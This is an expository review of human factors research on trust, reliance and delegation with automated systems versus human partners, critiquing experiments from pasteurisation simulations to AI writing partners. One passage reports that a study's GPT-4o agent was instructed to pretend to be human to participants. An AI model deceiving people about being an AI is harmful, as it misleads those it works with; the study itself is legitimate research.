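# Trust in automated systems and in human partners, and how it affects the checking of results

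## What trust, reliance and monitoring mean

Trust in automation is a subject of human factors psychology, the field that studies how people work with technical systems. Automation here means a machine, program or AI system that does a task a person would otherwise do, such as an autopilot or a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) dates the start of serious empirical work to the 1980s, when personal computers brought complex automation to many more people. Researchers have since asked when people hand work to a machine, how closely they check the results, and whether they would treat a human partner the same way. The findings on the last question conflict, partly because researchers have measured different things under the name of trust.

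Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, simulated a circuit-board inspector's job of catching defects that a robot has missed. In a Berlin laboratory, students searched 320 blurred images of boards by moving a small window of sharp focus across them. Some worked alone, and others saw red marks where the robot had found defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five in the last quarter. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. The analysis included 42 people, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The two groups did not differ significantly in the area they uncovered, the time they took or the effort they reported.

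*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) describes an experiment with the same task but a supposed colleague in the robot's place. Inspectors received images with marks from a "first inspector", which was actually a script the experimenters had written to be highly reliable. In both versions, the inspector relies on the partner by accepting the marks as they are, and monitors the partner by comparing the marks with the board. If the inspector could also choose which boards go to the partner, that would be delegation. The partner's reliability is the share of cases it gets right, which was about 95 percent for the Berlin robot over the whole session.

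### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Most of this research uses the definition in *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004). It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter, because an inspector who could see every defect at a glance would not need to trust anyone, and neither would an inspector for whom missed defects had no consequences.

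Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the risky state of depending on someone. Lee and See sort these definitions using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain, and reliance is the behaviour. For example, the inspector believes that the robot has caught every crack so far, comes to trust it, intends to skim its boards, and then does so.

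Reliance also depends on things other than trust. If a supervisor doubles the inspector's quota, the inspector will probably rely more on the robot's marks without trusting the robot any more than before. A pilot may trust an automated function and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People who are sure of their own skill and doubt the machine tend to keep manual control. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system modelled on their own behaviour, although it performed exactly as well as they did.

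Trust can also change while reliance stays the same. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a simulated juice pasteurisation plant that Lee and Moray built in the early 1990s. Faults lowered operators' trust, but the operators rarely switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control afterwards. Keeping the terms apart matters in practice because a researcher who defines trust as reliance will mistake the effect of a change in workload for a change in trust, and will miss a loss of trust that has not yet changed behaviour.

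Reliance also affects trust. People who never use a system learn little about it, so their trust has no chance to grow. Those who trust a system highly may monitor it less, and Lee and See point out that their trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Whether a given level of trust is too high depends on what the agent can do. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration. They plot trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Lee and See also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well differences in trust track differences in capability, so a person who trusts a poor system about as much as an excellent one has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment.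 An inspector with high specificity might trust the robot to find cracks but not scratches, or trust it less after the lighting changes.

The Berlin task shows how hard it is to recalibrate trust in practice. The robot got worse in the last quarter of the session, and the only sign was the defects it missed. Participants had to find one of these before they could recalibrate, so they had to be monitoring already.

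Calibration is also hard to measure, because a trust rating of 80 out of 100 has no natural equivalent in percent correct. Researchers can come closer to measuring it by asking people to estimate reliability, although such an estimate is strictly a belief, not trust. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, asked for this estimate after a simulated X-ray task. Participants put their advisor's reliability at 77 percent on average, but it was actually 90 percent for half of them and 100 percent for the rest.

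Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced a separate pair of terms for the behaviour. Misuse is "over-reliance on automation" and disuse is its "underutilization". Misuse can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse often follows from false alarms, and it also covers cases such as the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers altogether. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for the practice of automating a function without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it, whether by designers or managers. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

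Judging whether people rely on an aid too much or too little requires a standard. By Dzindolet and colleagues' standard, a rational decision maker relies on an aid only when doing so raises gains or cuts losses. Their experiments show how much the choice of measure matters. Participants saw photographs of terrain for about three quarters of a second each and judged whether a soldier was in them, with help from a program that was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. The researchers counted errors on slides that the program got wrong as misuse, and errors on slides that it got right as disuse. The rates were 27 and 13 percent respectively, so they concluded that misuse was more common.

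That measure is weaker than the definition behind it. A participant who followed the 90 percent program on every slide would be right nine times in ten, but would score as an extreme case of misuse because they would err on every slide the program got wrong and on no others. Following the program every time might well be the best policy for someone who has had less than a second to look.

A companion experiment met the standard for disuse more directly. Participants judged the slides before seeing the program's answer. They then chose whether a small reward should depend on their own answers or on the program's. Even among those who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent chose their own answers. Only 23 percent of participants explained such a choice by saying that they trusted the program less than themselves, which again suggests that distrust does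 not fully explain disuse.

Overtrust and misuse therefore often occur together, but they are different. The inspector with the doubled quota may seriously doubt the robot and still pass boards without checking them properly, which is misuse without overtrust.

Complacency and automation bias are two forms of over-reliance. Complacency means monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Checking takes time, so someone who checks a very reliable system only occasionally may be acting sensibly rather than complacently. Automation bias means letting a system's cue replace one's own search for and weighing of information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) notes that researchers had usually treated the two separately, and proposes a common account of them.

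### What a fair comparison needs

Cymek and colleagues compared work after a robot with work alone but had no group that worked after a human colleague, so the missed defects in Berlin do not yet show an effect specific to machines. They also summarise an earlier study of human pairs in which the second checker saw that the first made almost no errors, checked less often over time and missed more. To test whether it matters that the partner is a machine, an experimenter has to keep the partner's performance identical, including every error, and change only whether participants believe the partner is a person or a machine.

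In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) used a simulated pasteurisation plant in which operators could hand over control of a pump. In one condition they handed it to an automatic controller, and in another to what they believed was a second operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both, so the conditions differed in what operators believed about their partner. Rieger and colleagues used the same method to study advice, presenting the advisor as an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human.

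People might treat a partner labelled as human differently from one labelled as a machine, even when the two perform identically. Lee and See point out that people trust one another partly for loyalty and goodwill, which a machine does not have, though its designers had a purpose in building it. A human partner also forms a view of the person who delegates, and operators may feel that they share responsibility with a colleague but carry it alone beside a machine. A comparison that changes only the label is still valid, and it can show the effects of differences like these without mixing in differences in performance.

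*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the content of the advice varied as well as its source. Participants discussed reasoning questions by text with either the language model GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers called both "an advisor". Participants agreed with the model 83 percent of the time and with human advisors 65 percent of the time. But the model's messages were about four times as long, and when the assigned answer was true, human advisors still made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the model. The result is good evidence that the model was more persuasive, but it cannot show that people favour advice because it comes from a machine. Participants with a human advisor were persuaded about equally often whether they thought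 that advisor was a person or an AI.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) studies label and content together. Participants read financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. Some saw the correct source label, some saw a wrong one, and some saw none. Because each style appears with and without its own label, the researchers can separate a preference for the wording from a preference for the named source.

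Even when a study gives the human and the automated system identical performance, the comparison can go wrong, often because of how the human is described. "A person" might be a novice or a specialist, and participants will expect different things of each. Rieger and colleagues found higher stated trust in the human, contrary to many earlier studies, and they note that their human was a subject-matter expert while the human partners in earlier work were not. This difference may explain part of the conflict in the literature. Rieger and colleagues defend the expert as the more realistic choice, which seems right for loan decisions or X-rays, where people would not seek a second opinion from a beginner.

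Participants may also doubt the cover story. Rieger and colleagues concede that nobody can know how far their participants believed it, and say that earlier studies share the problem. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, 53 percent of the participants who had been talking to a human thought it was an AI. They had not been told that their partner was human, so this is not a failed cover story, but it shows how little people can tell from a text exchange and gives some idea of how common such doubt could be. If half of those in a "human partner" condition assume they are working with a machine, a real difference between the conditions will look about half its size, and a small one may not show up at all.

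The remaining flaw is treating ratings as a measure of behaviour. In the loan task of Rieger and colleagues, participants rated their trust in the human at 84.7 and in the AI at 76.4, but how far they departed from the advice did not depend on its source. Lee and See also cite work in which people said they preferred automated aids but then rejected them more often than human ones. Ratings also depend on the question. The participants in the loan task, who trusted the human more as an advisor, were less willing to be assessed by a human than by an AI.

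Kohn and colleagues explain the difficulty by noting that nobody can observe trust directly and that researchers must infer it from what people report, what they do or how their bodies respond. Behaviour is no single thing either. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, treat following advice, delegating decisions and reducing oversight as expressions of the same underlying trust. Often they will be, but an inspector can send every board to the robot and then go over each one with care, or keep most of the boards and never look at the few that come back. Evidence about machines and human partners therefore has to answer separately:

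- Whom do people say they trust? Questionnaires record this, and the answer depends on the wording and on how the experimenters describe the human.
- To whom do people give work? Here researchers count the tasks or the share of control that people hand over. Taking advice is a related form of reliance, since the person lets someone else do part of the judging.
- Whose work do people check? Time spent and area searched are only rough guides, because the students in Berlin who worked after the robot looked at nearly the whole board and still found fewer defects. The firmer test is to plant errors in the partner's work and count how many people catch.

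## Dividing work with a machine and with a person

Much of the research on how people hand work to a machine builds on the simulated pasteurisation plant that Lee and Moray used in the early 1990s. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and an operator could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Operators could switch at any time, so the share of time each pump or heater spent under automatic control directly measured how much they delegated. Lee and Moray made parts of the plant fail and asked the operators at intervals how much they trusted the controllers.

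Trust fell after a fault and took time to recover. Lee's (1992) dissertation on four experiments with the plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. The effect on delegation is less clear. Maehigashi, Miwa and Kojima (2018), in *Delegation of a task to a partner*, say that delegation fell and recovered along with trust in Lee and Moray's first experiment, whereas Dzindolet and colleagues emphasise how rarely the operators switched. Both descriptions could be right if the few switches mostly followed changes in trust. Even so, some operators must have lost trust in a controller and kept using it.

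Lee and Moray explained this by proposing that people use automatic control when they trust it more than their own skill, and manual control when the reverse holds. Suppose a fault lowers trust in the automatic control from 8 to 6 on a ten-point scale. An operator whose self-confidence is 4 would keep using it, but one whose self-confidence is 7 would switch to manual control.

In his second experiment, Lee tested this idea with a time-series model, a statistical model in which earlier trials can influence later ones. Trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each operator together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The model also worked in a third experiment with different faults, where the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Because the percentages include those biases, they do not measure the contribution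 of trust alone. Experience probably matters too, since Lee and See cite work in which pilots, who are used to automation, relied on it more than students did.

How much people use automatic control also seems to vary between studies of similar plants. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated a related experiment by Muir and Moray with undergraduates. Muir and Moray had found that trust depended first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In the 2021 study, faith was not the best predictor of trust, and participants used automatic control more than manual control. The level of delegation in any one simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much people delegate in general. Comparing two conditions of the same simulation gives better evidence, but Lee and Moray's plant had no condition with a human partner.

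### The same controller under two labels

In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky and colleagues added a condition in which operators believed their partner was human, although the same automatic controller always ran the pump. In the first of two experiments, higher trust went with more delegation in both conditions. The relationship had the same form, but it was weaker when operators believed their partner was human.

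The first experiment is evidence about how closely delegation follows trust, but it leaves open which partner gets more work. For example, operators might let a machine run the pump 20 percent of the time when they distrust it and 80 percent when they trust it, while the figures for a colleague are 45 and 55 percent. Trust matters much more for the machine, but if equal numbers of operators trust and distrust each partner, both partners run the pump half the time. If the colleague's figures were 65 and 75 percent, the link between trust and delegation would be just as weak, but the colleague would run the pump more often than the machine.

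In the second experiment, delegation to a human also depended on how trustworthy the operators thought they appeared. Those who thought they appeared untrustworthy were more likely to hand the pump to the human partner, but no more likely to hand it to the automatic controller. An operator who has made several mistakes might assume that a colleague has noticed, and might hand over the pump to avoid being seen making another. Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that human teams would benefit if people judged more accurately how others see them. One possible reason is that an operator who wrongly believes a colleague doubts them may give away work that they do well.

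Lee and See describe delegating to a machine and delegating to a person as only "slightly different". Like the original paper, they point to the operator's sense of sole responsibility when working with a machine. This could explain why trust and delegation are more closely linked with machines, since someone who expects to answer for the result has more reason to base delegation on how trustworthy the partner is.

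### Delegation as skill changes

Maehigashi and colleagues measured how much work people delegated and how closely delegation followed trust. Their participants steered a circle along a line that scrolled down a screen, and lost points whenever the circle left the line. They could press a button to hand the steering to a partner or take it back. The partner was always the same program, but the experimenters told 20 students that it was an automation system and 21 others that it was another participant in the room. The analysis excluded one student in the human condition who switched unusually often, leaving 20 people in each condition.

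The experimenters set the partner's capability and the participant's own capability separately at 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70. At 30 the circle could follow straight lines but had trouble with curves, and at 70 it could follow almost anything. Each participant went through all 25 combinations in random order, for 40 seconds each. Participants saw a message when the capabilities changed, but it gave no numbers, so they had to judge the capabilities from how well the circle followed the line. The best policy was to delegate whenever the partner was better.

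Maehigashi and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the average share of time that participants delegated in each condition. A logistic curve turns a score x, which can take any value, into a percentage between 0 and 100:

Delegation (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(−x))

With P for the partner's capability and S for the participant's own, the scores are:

- System partner: x = 0.059 + 0.038P − 0.046S
- Human partner: x = 0.509 + 0.022P − 0.031S

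Take a weak partner and a strong participant, with P at 30 and S at 70. For the system, x is 0.059 + 1.14 − 3.22, or about −2.02, which gives 12 percent. For the human, x is 0.509 + 0.66 − 2.17, or about −1.00, which gives 27 percent. The same calculation for two other combinations shows how the gap changes:

| Partner's capability | Own capability | Predicted delegation to a system | Predicted delegation to a human |
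|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 12% | 27% |
| 50 | 50 | 42% | 51% |
| 70 | 30 | 79% | 75% |

The larger coefficients for the system mean that people responded more strongly to changes in skill when the partner was a system than when it was a human. A ten-point improvement in the partner raises the odds of delegation (the share of time delegated divided by the share kept) by about 46 percent for a system and 25 percent for a human. The equations predict more delegation to the system than to the human in only three of the 25 combinations, all with a partner much better than the participant.

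The observed averages agree with this. Participants delegated significantly less to the system than to the human when they were better than their partner, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the partner was better. Across all combinations, participants gave the system 42.5 percent of the time and the human 50.8 percent. They also rated their trust in the system lower, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with 6.0 for the human.

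These results count against the idea that people generally trust machines too much and so give them too much work. Misuse, meaning delegation to a partner who does the job worse, was more common with the supposed human. Participants had to let the partner steer for a while to find out how good it was, so some delegation to a weak partner was reasonable. But this was true in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

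The experiment gives less support to its other main conclusion, that trust correlates with delegation only when the partner is a system. The correlation was .52 for the system and a non-significant .14 for the human. But with 20 people in each group, a standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about .2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People also varied much less in how much they delegated to the human, which tends to lower a correlation. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the first experiment of Lewandowsky and colleagues.

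Participants also rated their trust only once, after all 25 combinations. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) criticises such one-time measurements, because two people can report the same level of trust at one moment even if their trust has changed in different ways. Lee and Moray's repeated ratings were better suited to linking trust with the decisions people made at the time.

Some independent evidence supports the finding that delegation to a machine follows skill more closely. *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm* (Wahn and Schmitz, 2024) describes an experiment by Weis and Wiese in which people could pass arithmetic or social problems to an app, a robot or another human. A description of the assistant's expertise strongly affected how much people passed to the app, but had less effect for the robot and the human. This suggests that people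 may treat a machine with a humanlike role differently from a plain program.

### Equal shares for human partners

Maehigashi and colleagues think their participants tried to do as much work as a human partner did. On average, participants gave the human almost exactly half the work, and individual shares varied less than half as much as those given to the system. Three of the 20 participants in the human condition wrote that they had tried to equalise the time each side spent steering, and nobody in the system condition wrote anything similar. Three is a small number, but the question was open-ended and did not mention fairness.

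They use a separate explanation, the perfect automation schema, for why participants delegated less to the system overall. According to this schema, people expect machines to be flawless and quickly lose trust in machines that err. The system in this task made many errors by design.

In *Play fair*, Wahn and Wiese (2025) studied the division of work more directly. In their task, 19 circles appeared on a screen and six of them lit up briefly as targets. All the circles then turned the same colour and moved about for 11 seconds, and the participant had to point out the targets once they stopped. People can usually follow about four objects at most. Participants first worked alone, choosing how many targets to track. They then worked with a partner, who tracked the targets they left. Each correct answer from either side earned a point and each mistake lost one.

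The human partner was an assistant of the experimenters whom participants met briefly beforehand. The assistant then left the lab, and a program with perfect accuracy took over. Of 26 participants, 19 believed the story, five had doubts, and two did not believe it and were excluded from the analysis. Participants tended to split the targets evenly with the supposed human, and 18 of the remaining 24 said they had wanted to be fair.

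Wahn and Wiese compared these results with an earlier experiment in which participants knew their partner was a computer. Those participants tracked about three targets alone and two with the computer, leaving it the other four of the six. They reduced their own load more than participants with a human partner did, but the difference between the experiments was not statistically significant (p = .074) and may be due to chance.

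The comparison has other weaknesses. The two groups took part in separate experiments, without random assignment to a human or a computer partner. Limited capacity alone would also have led to a nearly even split, since participants in the companion experiments tracked about three targets when working alone. The supposed human also took 2.2 seconds to point out each target, a delay the experimenters added for realism. A participant who kept two targets and gave away four would have had to wait about four seconds for the partner to finish. If the computer answered at once, as the description of that task suggests, people had a practical reason to give it more targets.

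A second result has stronger statistical support. Participants tended to keep the targets that started close together, which are easier to track, but they did this less with a human partner than with a computer, so the human got easier targets (p = .013). Wahn and Wiese interpret this as consideration for the partner. Participants could instead have been protecting the joint score, because they thought the human was less capable. Most thought the human could track at most four targets and the computer more than six, although both partners were always right.

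Participants who believed that the computer could track more than six targets had little reason to keep any. Wahn and Schmitz suspected that those who still kept some were avoiding boredom, or felt that the experimenter was paying them to do something. To test this, they let anyone who gave all six targets to the computer work on a second task, a mental rotation puzzle on paper that paid 10 cents for each correct answer. But participants would lose five of the 15 euros they had been promised if accuracy in the tracking task fell below 90 percent, so handing everything to an unreliable computer was risky.

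With the puzzle available, participants handed the whole tracking task to the computer in 51 percent of trials. When the experimenters told them in advance that the computer made no errors, the figure rose to 82 percent. Across these experiments and two earlier ones without a puzzle, having the puzzle available explained 28 percent of the variance in how much people handed over, and knowing the computer's accuracy explained 8 percent. Removing the payment for the puzzles made no significant difference. Participants often said they handed over the task to avoid boredom, to earn money or because they trusted the computer. Some said they trusted it blindly, while others said they had first watched it for a few trials.

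The experiments show how much delegation can change even when the machine and its performance stay the same. Some of the apparent reluctance to trust a computer was a wish to have something to do. The experiments had no human partner, so they cannot show whether people would hand over the whole task as readily to a colleague.

### Sharing text with an AI agent

In these experiments the partner performed one narrow function and could not discuss the work. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) studied a freer kind of collaboration by randomly assigning 2,234 people to work with another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The pairs had 40 minutes, a chat window and a shared workspace where both partners could write text and choose or generate images. The agent ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and could do everything a participant could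 except submit an advertisement. The experiment took place in October 2024, and the figures here come from the paper's 19 October 2026 version.

People with an AI partner made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17 percent more of the writing. They also sent 56 percent more messages and finished 50 percent more advertisements per person. Their work shifted from writing to giving instructions, such as asking the agent to generate an image of a professional at a desk.

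Ju and Aral defined delegation as the partner's share of the characters that both sides contributed to the text. On average, AI partners contributed 58 percent and human partners 50 percent. The 17 percent increase in delegation is the difference between these shares, relative to the human partners' share.

The 50 percent average for human pairs follows from the definition of delegation. If one person writes 80 percent of the text, they have delegated 20 percent and their partner has delegated 80, so the average is 50, as it is for any other split. Two people might both want to leave most of the writing to the other, but they cannot both succeed, and the measure would not detect that wish. The AI agent was not trying to save effort. So the experiment shows that an AI partner wrote more than half of the text, but not that people are less willing to delegate to a human.

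Ju and Aral's method of attributing text in teams with an AI adds some uncertainty. They counted any change of more than ten characters at once as the agent's work, because the agent inserted whole phrases, whereas people typed. If a participant pasted in a sentence, it would probably have counted as the agent's too. The number of edits only measures typing. Someone who gets a new headline by sending one message makes no edits, but may have thought about the headline as carefully as someone who typed it.

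The extra delegation does not have to reflect trust, either. Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI until after the task, and they instructed the agent to pretend to be human. Afterwards, 94.5 percent of those with an AI partner were classed as having recognised it, although this includes anyone who chose the neutral midpoint of the scale. Only 57.4 percent of people in human pairs correctly identified their partner as human. Participants who recognised their AI partner delegated 59.5 percent of the text, compared with 52.6 percent among those who did not. The difference is not significant, and the second group had only 56 people. The survey also had no question about trust in the partner.

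Some of the evidence suggests that people delegated in response to good work. In the three minutes after a participant first praised the AI's work, the AI's share of the text was 6.6 percentage points higher than in the three minutes before. Praise had no such effect on a human partner's share. But the partner's writing speed rose after praise by an estimated 26 to 27 characters a minute in both kinds of team, although the estimate for human pairs was much less precise and not significant. The overall pattern also appeared too early for participants to have learned it gradually from the AI's performance. In the first tenth of the session, teams with an AI made 8.5 edits a minute and human pairs made about 42, a large gap even allowing for the second person typing.

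Delegating text to the agent was often sensible. Independent raters scored text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from human pairs, and within the human-AI teams, more delegation was associated with better text. Their images were slightly worse than those of human pairs, but the delegation measure covers only text. These results can be explained without assuming that participants trusted the agent more than it deserved.

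### Why the shares differ

People gave a human partner more work than they gave a machine in the line-tracing task, but tended to give a human less in the target-tracking task. Fairness best explains both results, if people aim for equal shares with another person. In line tracing, participants left to their own judgement kept most of the work, so an equal split meant giving the human more. In target tracking, they were inclined to give most of it away, so an equal split meant giving the human less. On this view, whether a machine gets more work than a colleague depends on how much people would hand over if fairness did not matter.

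None of these studies varied fairness directly, however, and people might divide work equally for another reason. Wahn and Wiese cite research showing that people tend to assume a partner is about as skilled as they are. Someone who assumes this will divide work equally even if they don't care about fairness. In the tracking task, participants' own explanations point to fairness as the reason, but people do not always know why they did something.

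Ju and Aral add the idea of social debt. Asking a colleague to do more than their share may overburden them and create an expectation of something in return, whereas an AI agent does not get tired or expect a favour. This fits the greater use of AI partners for writing, and it would also discourage people from giving a human too many targets. It does not explain why people in the line-tracing task let a human do work that they could have done better themselves. A wish for equal effort could explain this, because it can lead people to hand over work they would rather keep. Ju and Aral did not measure debt or a sense of obligation, so social debt remains a plausible but untested explanation of their result.

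The second experiment of Lewandowsky and colleagues directly supports a role for self-presentation, but it is hard to predict how self-presentation affects how much people delegate in total. A person who feels incompetent may delegate more to a human, while someone afraid of looking lazy may delegate less. The participants who met their supposed partner before tracking targets could have worried about looking lazy. That worry would be hard to distinguish from a concern for fairness, since most people would describe it as fairness if asked.

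Feeling responsible would lead people to keep more work for themselves when their partner is a machine. People delegated less to the system in line tracing, which fits this prediction, but contrary to it, people gave the computer four targets out of six. Those participants had little to lose from an error. The puzzle experiments are more informative because a bad decision could cost participants a third of their pay, and most still gave the computer everything once they knew it was accurate. Responsibility may therefore make people want evidence about a machine before they rely on it, without making them reluctant to delegate once they have it.

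The partner's speed matters mainly for the advertising experiment. The line-tracing program and the pasteurisation plant's controller each worked identically under both labels, so speed cannot explain the differences there. In the advertising experiment, GPT-4o could fill in a headline in a single edit, and the experimenters' program prompted it every ten seconds to act or wait. A fast partner will contribute more characters even if the participant has not decided who should write. The agent's instructions limited this effect by requiring it to consult the participant before each action, so participants probably gave at least some approval to much of its text.

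Ju and Aral acknowledge that they cannot separate the agent's behaviour from people's reactions to knowing that it is an AI. They propose two further experiments, one that tells only some participants that their partner is an AI, and one that varies the AI's ability while keeping the type of partner the same. A measure of delegation that does not force human pairs to average 50 percent would be just as useful. For example, one member of each pair could decide alone who writes what, as the participants in the tracking task did.

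## Expecting machines to be right, and reacting when they fail

Maehigashi and colleagues used the perfect automation schema to explain why students gave little work to an error-prone steering program. A schema is a set of expectations that people bring to a situation before they see any evidence, and this one leads to a prediction in four steps:

1. Someone who has never used a particular machine expects it to be right nearly every time.
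2. They trust it highly from the start, and more than they would trust a person.
3. The machine makes an error, which stands out because it contradicts the expectation.
4. Trust falls steeply and ends up lower than it would after the same error by a person, since everyone knows that people make mistakes.

If this is right, the same person may check a machine too little before its first error and refuse its help afterwards.

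### The soldier-detection experiments

The idea comes from the experiments in which students looked for a soldier in briefly shown photographs. In one, Dzindolet and colleagues told half the participants that they would get answers from a "contrast detector", a program that scanned each photograph for signs of a person, and told the other half that they would get the previous participant's answers. Both groups learned that their aid was not perfect. Before starting, participants estimated how many errors their aid would make on 200 slides.

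On average, participants expected 14 errors from the program and 46 from the person, or accuracies of 93 and 77 percent. Guessing on every slide would produce about 100 errors. Dzindolet and colleagues call this difference in expectations a "bias toward automation". It is a belief about accuracy, and is distinct from automation bias despite the similar name.

The estimate for the person may have been realistic, since the previous participant was another student who had the same brief look at each slide. The estimate for the program was optimistic compared with the programs in a related experiment, the best of which made about 20 errors in 200 slides, but participants could not have known this. They expected more from a machine than from an untrained person, though they might have expected better performance from a trained observer.

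*The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) compared the two kinds of aid in three experiments with nearly 275 students. Participants rated the automated aids more favourably than the human ones but were more likely to disuse the automated ones. Most staked their reward on their own answers even after learning that the automated aid was far more accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the perfect automation schema to explain the discrepancy between ratings and behaviour.

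Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, followed students' trust in a program over time. The students considered the program trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions. Explaining why the program might err raised both trust and reliance, even when the program did not deserve them, probably because students then expected errors and were less alarmed by them. The explanation did not help students tell a good program from a bad one.

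Some of the disuse had reasons unrelated to machine errors. Among participants who learned that they and their aid had made about the same number of errors, 71 percent said they kept their own answers because switching would not earn them more, which was correct. Others felt they ought to earn the reward themselves. Participants with a human aid gave this reason more often (24 of 55) than those with the program (9 of 54), so it cannot explain why people disused machines more.

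A general preference for one's own judgement probably matters as well. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from a supposed human and an automated aid, and found high disuse of both.

Participants may also not have known how well they performed compared with the program. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises the 2003 experiments and reports that disuse disappeared when participants received continuous feedback on the program's performance relative to their own. If disuse had come from a lasting prejudice against machines that had made mistakes, it would have been harder to remove.

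### How much one error should count

Suppose the program and the previous participant each make 30 errors in 200 slides. That is twice as many as people expected from the program and a third fewer than they expected from the person, so people are disappointed by the program and pleasantly surprised by the person.

That does not mean people should now prefer the person. A common way to calculate how an expectation should change is to treat it as if it came from a number of imagined earlier answers. If someone expects accuracy m and holds that expectation as firmly as if they had seen n answers, then after one more answer the expectation should be:

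New expectation = (n × m + f) / (n + 1)

Here f is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If n is 10 for both partners, one error lowers the expected accuracy of the program from 93 to about 85 percent, and that of the person from 77 to 70 percent. The program's expected accuracy falls slightly more but remains well above the person's. A correct answer would have raised it by less than one point, so even a perfectly rational user changes their expectation far more after an unexpected error than after an expected success.

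The program ends up rated below the human partner only if people hold their expectation of it less firmly. With an n of 2, one error lowers the program's expected accuracy from 93 to 62 percent. People might react this way if they believe a machine either works perfectly or not at all, because a single error then suggests that it is broken.

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015) supports this distinction. Its questionnaire measures high expectations of automation separately from all-or-none thinking about it. In two studies, participants answered the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. According to the summary in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), the two scores were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how far trust fell after an error. The people who expect the most from a machine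 are therefore often not the ones who lose the most trust when it fails, although the schema treats the two reactions as parts of one process.

Another experiment also suggests that high expectations can survive some errors. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, describe a simulated warehouse task by Barg-Walkow and Rogers. All participants worked with a system that was right 75 percent of the time, but the experimenters told different groups that it was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. Those told 60 or 75 percent underestimated the system, while those told 90 percent estimated its reliability more accurately. If disappointment had driven the estimates, the group told 90 percent should have given the lowest ones. Their high expectations seem instead to have offset a general tendency to underestimate imperfect machines.

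High expectations of automation may even help people calibrate their trust. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images of baggage for weapons. Zhang and colleagues describe an aid that started at 60, 80 or 100 percent reliability and then ran at 80 percent. Participants with high expectations of automation responded more strongly to changes in its reliability. This would be an overreaction only if their estimates changed more than the aid's performance did.

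### Experts, novices and machines

The schema became a general account of how trust in machines differs from trust in people, notably in Madhavan and Wiegmann's *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007). In *Effects of information source, pedigree, and reliability on operator interaction with decision support systems* (2007), they also tested how much the comparison depends on the partner's supposed skill, by describing advisors as human or automated and as novices or experts. Based on the descriptions alone, participants trusted an automated novice more than a human novice, but a human expert more than an automated expert. Participants still expected automation to be more reliable in both cases.

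Madhavan and Wiegmann then had people screen luggage with advisors that were right 90 or 70 percent of the time. When the advisors were right 70 percent of the time, their errors led people to use the automated expert less than the human expert. This result matches the last step of the schema, at least for a machine that people consider an expert and that is often wrong.

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey later found a different pattern in three online experiments. They described the same advisor as a deep neural network, a conventional decision support system with a fixed algorithm, or a colleague with considerable experience. Participants studied some information for five seconds, saw the advisor's recommendation, and then made the final decision.

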